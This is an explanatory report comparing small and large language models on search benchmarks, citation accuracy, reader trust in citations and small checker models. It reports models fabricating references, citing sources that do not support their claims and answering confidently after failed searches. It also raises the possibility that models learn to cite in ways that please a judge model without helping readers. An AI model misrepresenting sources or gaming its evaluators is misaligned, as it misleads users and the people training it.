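The search part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives every model the same tool for querying the Brave search engine. Many of its 1,884 questions need more than one step. For example, one question is about the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave a special status to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978. A model has to identify the drug before it can look for the date.

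The published results on Google's leaderboard include no small local models. The nearest substitute is GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5 whose size is not public. The table compares GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 on the closed-book and search parts.

| Result | GPT-5 mini, memory | GPT-5, memory | GPT-5 mini, search | GPT-5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16% | 56% | 68% | 78% |
| Declined | 68% | 13% | 23% | 9% |
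| Wrong | 16% | 31% | 10% | 13% |
| Error share of answers | 50% | 36% | 13% | 15% |

GPT-5 is 40 points more accurate than GPT-5 mini from memory and 10 points more accurate with search. GPT-5 mini also gives slightly fewer wrong answers in the search part because it declines more often, so a user who can accept some refusals might get about the same reliability from the cheaper model. However, the two parts use different questions, so the change from 40 points to 10 doesn't exactly measure what search contributes.

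Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash follow the same pattern. Pro leads by 32.5 points when the models answer from memory and by about 4 when they can search. Among the top models, those that know more still tend to do better with search. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both the memory and search parts in March 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same questions with and without search, so its results cover all four cases directly. AI agents wrote 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, using facts that emerged after 1 January 2026. A typical question needs information from about four websites. Each model could make up to 40 calls to a Google search tool and a tool for reading pages.

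| Model | English, no search | English, search | Chinese, no search | Chinese, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.8% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2.9% | 42.0% | 3.1% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.0% | 46.2% | 14.0% | 38.3% |

In English, the 27B model with search answered almost three times as many questions as Opus without it. When both had search, Opus answered nearly twice as many as the 27B model, and its lead grew from 6 to 21 points. On FACTS, the gap was smaller with search because GPT-5 could answer many more questions from memory than GPT-5 mini. On the English questions, neither model could answer many from memory, so Opus had more room to extend its lead with search.

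The two Qwen models did about equally badly from memory, but the larger one led by 17 points when both could search. The larger model must owe most of that lead to finding and combining information better, since neither model had stored many of the answers.

A larger model does not always score higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered only 16.5 per cent of the English questions with search, fewer than Qwen3.5 27B. Many of its attempts ran past the limit of 40 tool calls. The smaller V4-Flash had the same problem at the highest reasoning setting, and lowering the setting by one level raised its score from 16.5 to 34.5 per cent.

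The questions are hard for people too. Six people with a web browser but no AI assistant solved 22 per cent of the questions they tried within two hours each. Human checkers found fault with about 12 per cent of a sample of the questions, so no model could be expected to score 100 per cent.

The number of searches can matter as much as the choice of model. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) varied how often models could search while answering HotpotQA questions. The local model Qwen3 14B reached 75 per cent with planning and unlimited searches, while OpenAI's cloud model o4-mini reached 70 per cent with one search and 86 per cent with two.

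### Questions that take many searches

OpenAI's BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. A question may describe a person by five obscure facts and never name anyone, so no single search leads to the answer.

Several teams have trained small models for this kind of work, usually called deep research. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports 24.1 per cent on BrowseComp for a 4B model, 4.5 points more than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) reports 31.4 per cent for an 8B model and lists another 4B model, RE-TRAC, at 30.0. Two much larger open models, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 397B, scored 62 and 69 per cent in their developers' own tests. The tools differed between tests, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of a gap of 30 points or more.

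The same small models can score much better on another test. A 4B model described in *LiteResearcher* (2026) scored 71.3 per cent on the text questions of GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, matching Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 71.2. On BrowseComp, where a question can require more than 20 web pages, it often filled its 128,000-token context window and its performance got worse.

*Beyond Scaling* (2026), which argues for running AI agents on personal devices, similarly describes small models as already good enough for scheduling, summaries and most uses of software tools, but accepts that a large gap remains in tasks that need deep knowledge of the world.

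BrowseComp scores may also be inflated. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that some of the answers have leaked into public data. Qwen3.5 397B scored 42 per cent on their new English questions, compared with 69 per cent on BrowseComp, though the new questions may be harder.

*DR Tulu* (2025) presents an 8B model trained to write long research reports rather than short answers. Such reports have no single correct answer for software to check, so the developers scored them against rubrics, or lists of criteria, that changed during training. They released the model and its training data, but describe it mainly as a research tool and advise human oversight where mistakes would be serious. A high score on BrowseComp would not show that such a model's reports are free of false claims.

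### Separating the search from the reading

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every model could use the same search engine on the same text. It kept 830 BrowseComp questions after people confirmed that the collection contained enough evidence to answer them, and added many documents that looked relevant but did not give the answer. The table shows results with the paper's best search tool. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much gpt-oss reasons.

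| Model | Correct | Searches per question | Correct when given all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 10.4% | 0.9 | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B, low effort | 13.4% | 1.9 | not reported |
| gpt-oss 20B, high effort | 34.6% | 23.9 | not reported |
| gpt-oss 120B, high effort | 42.9% | 18.4 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 8.7 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 21.7 | not reported |

Qwen3 32B could answer most of the questions once it had the right documents. In about 6 per cent of cases, the evidence did not fit in its context window, and these cases account for over a third of its errors in that test. Its main weakness was that it searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool.

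The gpt-oss results suggest that this weakness comes more from behaviour than from size. At high effort, the 20B model searched about 13 times as often as at low effort and answered more than twice as many questions. It scored within a point of GPT-4.1 and 8 points below the 120B gpt-oss model, but still far below GPT-5, which made slightly fewer searches.

A model can stay confident after a failed search. Qwen3 32B still gave wrong answers confidently, with a gap of about 60 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 28 points for gpt-oss 20B at high effort and 9 for GPT-5. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had a gap of 55 points.

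Small models have since improved a great deal. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on three collections, using the same search software for both. The software finds long passages but shows the model only the most relevant snippet from each, and the model can request more of the surrounding text.

| Collection | Documents | Questions | Qwen3.8 27B | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
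|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,000 | 830 | 87.1% | 94.9% | 7.8 points |
| Wikipedia | 6 million | 232 | 34.1% | 51.3% | 17.2 points |
| ClimbMix, a large web collection | 553 million | 57 | 35.1% | 68.4% | 33.3 points |

On the smallest collection, the 27B model scored 87 per cent, close to GPT-5.4, and made 5 searches per question while GPT-5.4 made 17. Qwen3 32B scored 10 per cent on the same questions in 2025, but with different search software and a different grader.

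The gap was wider on the larger collections. Small models may cope badly with more documents, but each collection has its own questions, so harder questions could explain some of the difference. The last collection also has only 57 questions, which makes its result less certain. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the comparison may understate the present gap.

Better software can make up for a weaker model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3.8 27B with CORE scored 87.1 per cent, while GPT-5.4 with an older open-source program scored 84.7 per cent. Vuong and colleagues also tested a 30B model that Alibaba trained for research. It answered 4.6 per cent of the questions without search, 62.6 per cent with a basic search tool and 80.1 per cent with the full software.

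### How missing knowledge leads to worse searches

A model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, one FACTS question is which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. A model that recalls that David Chase created the show can look up his films and find *Grave of the Vampire*. A model that can't recall his name has to make an extra search, and one that recalls the wrong name will look up the wrong person's films. It may then cite a real web page for a wrong answer.

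This matters more for hard questions, because using the question itself as the search query rarely works. When Chen and colleagues did this with each full BrowseComp question, the first five results from their best search tool included only 14.5 per cent of the documents needed. A model has to guess which clue will narrow the search most. If it recognises a likely answer, it can search for that name and check the other clues against it.

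None of these experiments changed a model's stored knowledge while keeping its other abilities the same, so they can't show how many failed searches are due to missing knowledge. The gpt-oss results show that persistence also matters, since the 20B model found far more of the evidence at high effort with the same stored knowledge. Both broader background knowledge and better reasoning probably helped Qwen3.5 397B beat the 27B version on EvoBrowseComp.

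A larger model can write worse search queries than a smaller one. Dao and Vu compared 4B and 8B models on a tenth of SimpleQA with reasoning switched on, and the 4B model scored 71.0 per cent against the 8B model's 62.2. In the failures they examined, the 8B model added a date filter that excluded the right pages and then made up an answer, while the 4B model just searched for the subject.

### Searching the web or an offline collection

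A live web search covers recent events and obscure subjects, but it sends information off the user's machine. Local Deep Research's description includes the words "Everything Local & Encrypted", yet every run in its published records sent queries to Serper, an outside service. The program can also search private documents, so a user who wants privacy has to check which source it is using.

Search queries can reveal private information. If someone asks a local model to explain a hospital letter, the model may put the diagnosis and drug names into its searches. The search company receives those words even if the letter never leaves the laptop, and the websites the program opens can see the user's IP address.

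An offline index avoids this exposure, but it covers only what the user has downloaded. The Wikipedia collection in the CORE study dates from November 2023, so it lacks the 2026 facts needed to answer the EvoBrowseComp questions. More than 90 per cent of those questions also require information from at least three websites.

Storage limits the size of an offline index. Pandey's embedding search used 1,024 numbers for each passage. At two bytes per number and one passage per document, an index of 6 million Wikipedia articles would take about 12 GB, and one of ClimbMix's 553 million documents about 1.1 TB. Real indexes would be larger, since long documents need several passages and the text itself must be stored too. A home computer can therefore hold a searchable Wikipedia fairly easily, but storing a large part of the web is much less practical.

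More documents can replace some parameters. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao et al., 2024) tested this with a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Results on factual questions kept improving as the collection grew, and a smaller model with a large collection beat a larger model without one. As with RETRO, this comparison does not show that a bigger collection makes up for a smaller model when both models can search.

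Adding documents can also lower accuracy if the collection already contains the answers. Chen and colleagues expanded their collection from 100,000 to 9.8 million documents by adding general web pages. With embedding search, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent, probably because irrelevant pages displaced useful ones. With keyword search, it rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per cent, because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. Someone building an offline index will usually gain more from documents on the subjects they ask about than from a random sample of the web.

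Accuracy also depends on the embedding model used for search. Replacing a 0.6B embedding model with an 8B one raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.1 to 10.4 per cent. On a home computer, the larger embedding model leaves less memory for the model that writes the answer, though the software can run them one after the other if the user is willing to wait.

Small models may also do better when they don't have to direct the search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) tested local models on questions about scientific software. In one set-up, the models worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and chose which files to inspect. In the other, software prepared explanations of the code in advance and supplied the relevant ones with each question. The same models did substantially worse when they had to choose the files. For a fixed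 set of documents, the computer can prepare the explanations once, overnight if necessary, and reuse them for every later question.

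## Do cited sources show that an answer is true?

A cited source lets readers check an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is true. Retrieval almost eliminates references to sources that don't exist, even in small models. More often, the source is real but doesn't support the statement, and this also happens in frontier models with web search. Few readers open the sources, yet people trust an answer more when it has citations.

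### How a system attaches sources

A model without retrieval has to write its references from memory, so it may give the author, title and year of a paper that does not exist.

With retrieval, the software usually numbers the passages it puts in the prompt, the model writes a number after each statement, and the software turns each number into a link. If the prompt contains five passages and the model cites passage 9, a simple program can catch the mistake. This check works equally well for a model of any size, but it doesn't show whether a passage that is in the prompt supports the statement citing it.

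Some systems find sources only after the answer is complete, so the sources have no influence on it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built one for an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. It sent each question to ChatGPT, searched Google for pages relevant to the reply, and attached the top results. Such a search tends to find pages that agree with the answer. If a model replies that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, searching for that sentence will turn up pages that repeat the myth.

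The fourth method is verbatim quotation, in which the answer includes the exact words it relies on. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) compares two ways of doing this. In Anthropic's citation feature, as the paper reconstructs it, the model names a chunk of a document and the software copies that chunk into the answer. The quotation is exact because the model doesn't write it, but it can be a whole paragraph long. The paper's own Pleias-RAG models write out the quotation themselves, so they can trim it to the relevant words but can also copy it wrongly.

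### Four ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist, and a dead link to a page that was once real has much the same effect on a reader. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) audited ten cloud models with web search and found that 2.1 to 15.5 per cent of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that were no longer accessible. One model cited the official US climate assessment at a government web address that had closed months earlier.

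A real source may not support the statement that cites it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a reference to the paper that introduced the benchmark. The reference is correct, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time, so checking only that the paper exists would not reveal the error.

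A source can also support the statement and be wrong itself. If a boiler manufacturer's leaflet misprints the length of the warranty, a model that cites it accurately will repeat the mistake. Large audits rarely check whether the sources are true. Seo and colleagues checked whether the type of source suited the subject, and judged 27.1 per cent of citations unsuitable, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. That figure doesn't measure how many sources were wrong, because a blog can be right and an official page can be out of date.

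Finally, the model may not have based its answer on the source it cites. Suppose it recalls from training that boilers often have seven-year warranties, answers "seven years", and then cites a leaflet that happens to agree. The leaflet supports the answer, but the model would have said the same if the leaflet had said ten years, so the citation is no reason to trust its other answers. A reader can't detect this from a single answer, but can test for it by changing the number in a copy of the leaflet and asking again in a new conversation.

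### Scoring a cited paragraph

Two measures show how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. A citation counts as helping if it supports the statement on its own, or if the other citations would not be enough without it.

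For example, a local model has three household documents: the installer's invoice (A), the leaflet for the current boiler (B), and the leaflet for the previous boiler (C). The model writes these five sentences.

| Sentence | Documents cited | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installer fitted your boiler on 14 May 2022. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Its warranty lasts seven years from installation. | B, C | Yes | 1 of 2 |
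| The warranty therefore ends in May 2029. | A, B | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It covers accidental damage. | B | No | 0 of 1 |
| You must have the boiler serviced every year. | None | No | None given |

The citations fully support three of the five sentences, so recall is 60 per cent. Four of the six citations help, so precision is 67 per cent. In the third sentence, A and B both count because the end date depends on both. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 63 per cent.

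The last sentence may well be true, but it lowers recall because it has no citation. If leaflet B contained a misprint, none of the scores would change. These measures can detect when a source is missing or doesn't support the answer, but not when the source is false or the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

Citation checks can also be too strict. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) scored each sentence separately and found that a citation in an adjacent sentence often supported a sentence that had none.

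### An 8B model that cites scientific papers

Asai and colleagues built OpenScholar to answer questions about scientific literature. It searches 45 million open-access papers, the web and an academic search service. A small model ranks the passages by relevance, and the writing model drafts an answer with citations from the most relevant ones. The writing model then lists up to three improvements, searches again if something is missing, and revises the draft. Finally, it checks the statements that need a source and adds any missing citations.

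The system can use different models to write its answers. One is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Asai and colleagues trained on examples the 70B version produced using the same procedure. They compared it with ordinary models that listed references from memory.

| Share of cited papers that do not exist | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, from memory | 78.1% | 96.6% |
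| GPT-4o, from memory | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar with the trained 8B model | 0% | 0% |

The larger models invented somewhat fewer papers in computer science, but all three invented nearly everything they cited in biomedicine. OpenScholar invented none because its citations point to passages it has already retrieved.

The next table shows how well the citations supported the text when the models had retrieval. "Plain" means the model received the retrieved passages and answered once, and "full" means the whole OpenScholar procedure. The first column of figures gives a correctness score, based largely on marking criteria written by experts, and the others give citation F1 scores.

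| Writing model | Retrieval | Correctness, computer science | Citations, computer science | Citations, mixed sciences | Citations, biomedicine | Citations, neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 46.7 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Plain | 48.5 | 24.5 | 41.4 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 52.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| Trained 8B | Full | 51.1 | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
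| Llama 3.1 70B | Full | 52.5 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | Full | 57.7 | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |

The most direct comparison by size is between the two Llama models with plain retrieval, where the 70B model cited much better than the 8B model on three of the four sets and slightly worse on the fourth. With the full procedure, the trained 8B model cited nearly as well as the 70B model on three sets and better than GPT-4o on three. In computer science, GPT-4o still gave the most correct answers, although another system had the best citations.

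Ranking the passages made the biggest difference. Without it, the trained 8B model's citation score in computer science fell from 47.9 to 28.2, compared with 42.3 without the special training and 44.0 without the final citation check. Someone building a local system may therefore gain more from a good ranking model than from a specially trained writing model.

When Asai and colleagues gave the ordinary 8B model more passages, up to 25, its citation score fell as low as 10. The trained 8B model and the 70B model both stayed around 40.

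Sixteen scientists also compared the system's answers with 108 answers written by experts, who had spent nearly an hour on each.

| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 69.7% |
| OpenScholar, trained 8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 72.1% |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 80.0% |

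An 8B model with retrieval therefore did considerably better than a frontier model of its time without retrieval. But we can learn little about the citations from these ratings. Asai and colleagues read 59 of the scientists' explanations and found that 29 per cent mentioned how much the answer covered and only 9 per cent mentioned citations. OpenScholar's answers were also at least twice as long as the experts', though length can't explain the whole preference, since shortened answers from the GPT-4o version still won or tied 75 per cent of the time. Some scientists complained that the cited papers were outdated or were not the most important ones on the subject.

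*Nature* published the research in February 2026, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers still say such systems cannot fully automate scientific literature review.

The models in these tests date from 2024, but *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It found that small models with suitable retrieval can approach the performance of larger ones on tasks that need cited answers. Larger models were still better at complex reasoning, and long inputs with irrelevant text harmed the small ones more.

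### Very small models trained to quote

The two Pleias-RAG models have 350 million and about 1 billion parameters. Langlais and colleagues report that models this small have run legal assistants on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. After each statement, the model writes the source's number and a quotation from it. For example, if asked when a county tax office opens, it gives the hours and quotes the sentence that lists them.

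Langlais and colleagues trained the models on about 3 million examples built from openly licensed text. For each example, they picked a passage, had another model write a question that the passage could answer, and searched for further passages. A 12B model then wrote the reasoning and a cited answer. In about 5 per cent of the examples, they swapped in an unrelated question so the models would learn to say that the sources didn't answer it. They also varied the number of sources, because an early version trained on a fixed number sometimes made up the rest when given fewer.

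On HotpotQA, both models did about as well as general models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The 350M model also fully or partly solved 407 of the 864 questions that both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B got wrong. These benchmark scores measure whether the answers are right, not whether the quotations are exact or support the statements.

Langlais and colleagues found that a model that quotes its sources can still fail to say when they lack the answer. When they asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife is and supplied texts about the chess player that never mention her, the model wrote about his life instead of saying that the information was missing. The quotations in such an answer could all be accurate and still not answer the question.

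### Checking every cited claim against the full text

HalluHard is a harder test of citation than most because its questions need long answers and its grader reads the sources in full. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up as the user, so every conversation contains three answers. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text.

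For the first three subjects, software picked out individual claims that came with a source, then searched the web and read the source, including PDF files. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as described or didn't fully support the claim. Fan and colleagues checked up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. For programming, they measured the share of whole answers that included a package, function or installation command that doesn't exist.

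| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same, with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
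| The same, with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 75.8% | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77.1% | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% |

Without search, the open models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi did about as badly as the cheaper closed models and clearly worse than the best closed ones. All three are far too large for a home computer, so a small local model that cites from memory would probably do no better. Fan and colleagues did not test the open models with search because the services hosting them didn't offer it, so HalluHard can't show how a local model with search compares with Opus.

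Search halved Opus's average rate, but it did not help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus's in programming rose slightly.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported how often the source didn't exist or had the wrong details. Subtracting that figure from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them.

| Research questions | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, claim unsupported |
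|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers. It halved the second problem for Opus but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often can't open the PDF files that contain the details of research papers. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopaedias, which are easier to read. Opus's lower rate may therefore be partly due to its easier sources.

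The rates are high partly because the test is strict. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and a legal reference fails if a single detail, such as the year, is wrong. The grader also makes mistakes. On about 120 research claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97 per cent of the time on whether the source was right, but only 88 per cent on whether it supported the claim.

In the three subjects with citations, models made more errors later in the conversation. One cause is that a model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it repeats errors from them. Depending on the model, between 4 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in first answers came up again later. In programming, errors became less common, probably because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. After finding a false reference, it is better to start a new conversation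 than to ask the model to continue.

Fan and colleagues tested separately whether models do worse on questions about things that don't exist or things that are obscure. They asked short questions about invented artworks and papers, then used the same wording for real artworks from local galleries and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline questions about invented items and more likely to give false answers about obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that training data usually contains some trace of an obscure item, which is enough to prompt a guess but too little to produce a correct answer.

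However, models don't reliably recognise invented things. Dasu and colleagues found that most models accepted plausible names of software packages that don't exist. Someone who wants to test a local model should ask about obscure things they know well, since a model that rejects an obviously fictional painting may still make up the date of a real one.

### Products that search also cite badly

The largest recent audit is Seo and colleagues' study of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They gave each model the same 11,200 real questions, taken from 28 online communities covering subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini compare each citing sentence with the page. Of about 761,000 citations, 30.6 per cent misrepresented the source. In most of these cases, the page contained nothing like the claim.

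No model did well at both choosing sources and representing them accurately. GPT-5 rarely chose an unsuitable type of source (8.0 per cent of citations) but misrepresented 42.3 per cent of what it cited. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3 per cent, but 30.1 per cent of its sources were unsuitable. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader could not have used the conclusion alone to tell which citations were sound. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, and most or all of those citations did not support the text.

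Even when a model misrepresents few of its sources, most of its answers can contain an error if each cites many sources. Claude Sonnet misrepresented 13.1 per cent of its sources, but it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, so 63 per cent of its answers misrepresented at least one source. When all kinds of flaws are counted, between 71 and 96 per cent of answers had at least one bad citation, depending on the model.

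More expensive models were not much better at citing sources than cheaper ones from the same company. Sonnet and Haiku misrepresented sources at nearly the same rate, GPT-5 did so 2.6 points less often than GPT-5 mini, and Google's Pro model did so 3.1 points more often than its cheaper one. Differences between companies accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the companies' search systems, though the companies also train their models differently. Both this result and OpenScholar's suggest that the software that finds and ranks sources can matter more than model size.

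In the audit, the researchers could download only 58 per cent of the cited addresses, mostly because forums and similar sites blocked their software. They think the true failure rates are higher, since forums are often unsuitable sources. But if their software copied only part of a page, an accurate citation could look unsupported. Their results closely matched human annotators' judgements, although the annotators worked from the same kind of data.

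Journalists found similar problems in answers about the news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had major factual errors.

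Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the EBU-BBC study covered 2,709 answers from the free versions, so the paid versions may have done better. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information and digital services.

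Legal research tools are closer to what someone might build at home, since they answer from a collection of trusted documents. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, according to the abstract of the preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims with over 200 legal questions in the published version (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so more than 34 per cent of the time.

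GPT-4, a general-purpose model, had a hallucination rate of 43 per cent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on a legal research site. The specialised tools did better, but they still made errors even with good documents. These results are also old, and the products have probably changed since the tests, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

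### Do readers open the sources?

These failures would matter less if people checked the citations, but most people don't. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 people asked their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, while others saw answers with one or five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the user pointed at it. People checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10 per cent.

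*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users of several commercial assistants showed slightly more interest in references, but still not much. ChatGPT's users were the most active, pointing at about 22 per cent of references and clicking on about 12 per cent. Users were highly satisfied even with assistants whose references were less accurate.

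Citations can increase trust in an answer even when they are irrelevant to it. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, but they still raised it. People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

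Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine set questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding references made participants more trusting of the answers and more willing to share them. Broken or invented references had the same effect as valid ones.

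The experiments had conflicting results on whether people can tell good citations from bad ones. This is probably because Ding and colleagues' random links were often about an obviously different subject, while an invented reference can look relevant. Language models' bad citations tend to be of this second kind, so Li and Aral's result probably applies better to everyday use.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared how people and four open models chose between pairs of cited scientific answers, and found that citations influenced the models differently from the people. Developers often use such models to judge answers in training, so a model could learn to cite in ways that earn higher ratings from the judge without helping the reader.

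People who use a local model have reason to be careful with programs that add links to every answer, because the links make a small model's mistakes more convincing to users who don't open them. People point to references more readily than they open them, so a program that shows the quoted passage beside each statement may get more users to check.

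## Can checking an answer against its sources remove the errors that remain?

A checker can remove most of the unsupported claims from an answer, but it also rejects some sound claims and can't detect errors in the sources. Small models trained for checking do it almost as well as frontier models. Frontier models' answers need checking too. On Vectara's summarisation leaderboard in October 2026, the latest models from four leading developers hallucinated in 6.5 to 19.2 per cent of their summaries, according to Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper by the founders of a company that sells a checker.

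### How a checker works

Suppose a local model writes that a boiler's seven-year warranty covers accidental damage, and cites the manufacturer's leaflet. The software splits the sentence into one claim about the warranty's length and another about accidental damage. It gives the checker each claim and the leaflet, and the checker returns a score between 0 and 1. A claim that scores above a threshold, usually 0.5, counts as supported. The leaflet gives the length of the warranty but doesn't mention accidents, so the claim about damage should fail. The software can then delete that claim, rewrite it to match the leaflet, or keep it with a warning.

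When a claim cites several documents, a simple checker compares the claim with each document separately and accepts it if any one of them supports it. The warranty's end date would fail this test because it depends on both the leaflet and the installer's invoice. Joining the two documents before checking the claim avoids the problem.

Splitting sentences into separate facts takes time and doesn't always raise accuracy. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) found that checking each fact separately raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered their own small checker's by 1.4, while requiring two to four times as many checks. But splitting does show which part of a sentence is wrong, and it may help with long summaries. Hobbs and Hinson's system correctly judged 15 news summaries that a single reading got wrong, eight of them by isolating one false detail.

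### Checkers that run on a home computer

Most comparisons use LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which draws on 11 datasets where people have marked whether a document supports a claim. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50 per cent.

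| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770M | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 77.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7B | 77.4% |
| Nimble v4 | 9B | 77.8% |
| ThinknCheck | 1B, at 4 bits | 78.1% |
| Nimble v4 max | 27B | 79.5% |
| Unnamed frontier model, 2026 | Undisclosed | 79.6% |

The scores for MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4 come from an earlier version with ten datasets, and the unnamed frontier model judged only about a tenth of the claims. A score on the full set has a margin of error of about one point either way, so small differences mean little.

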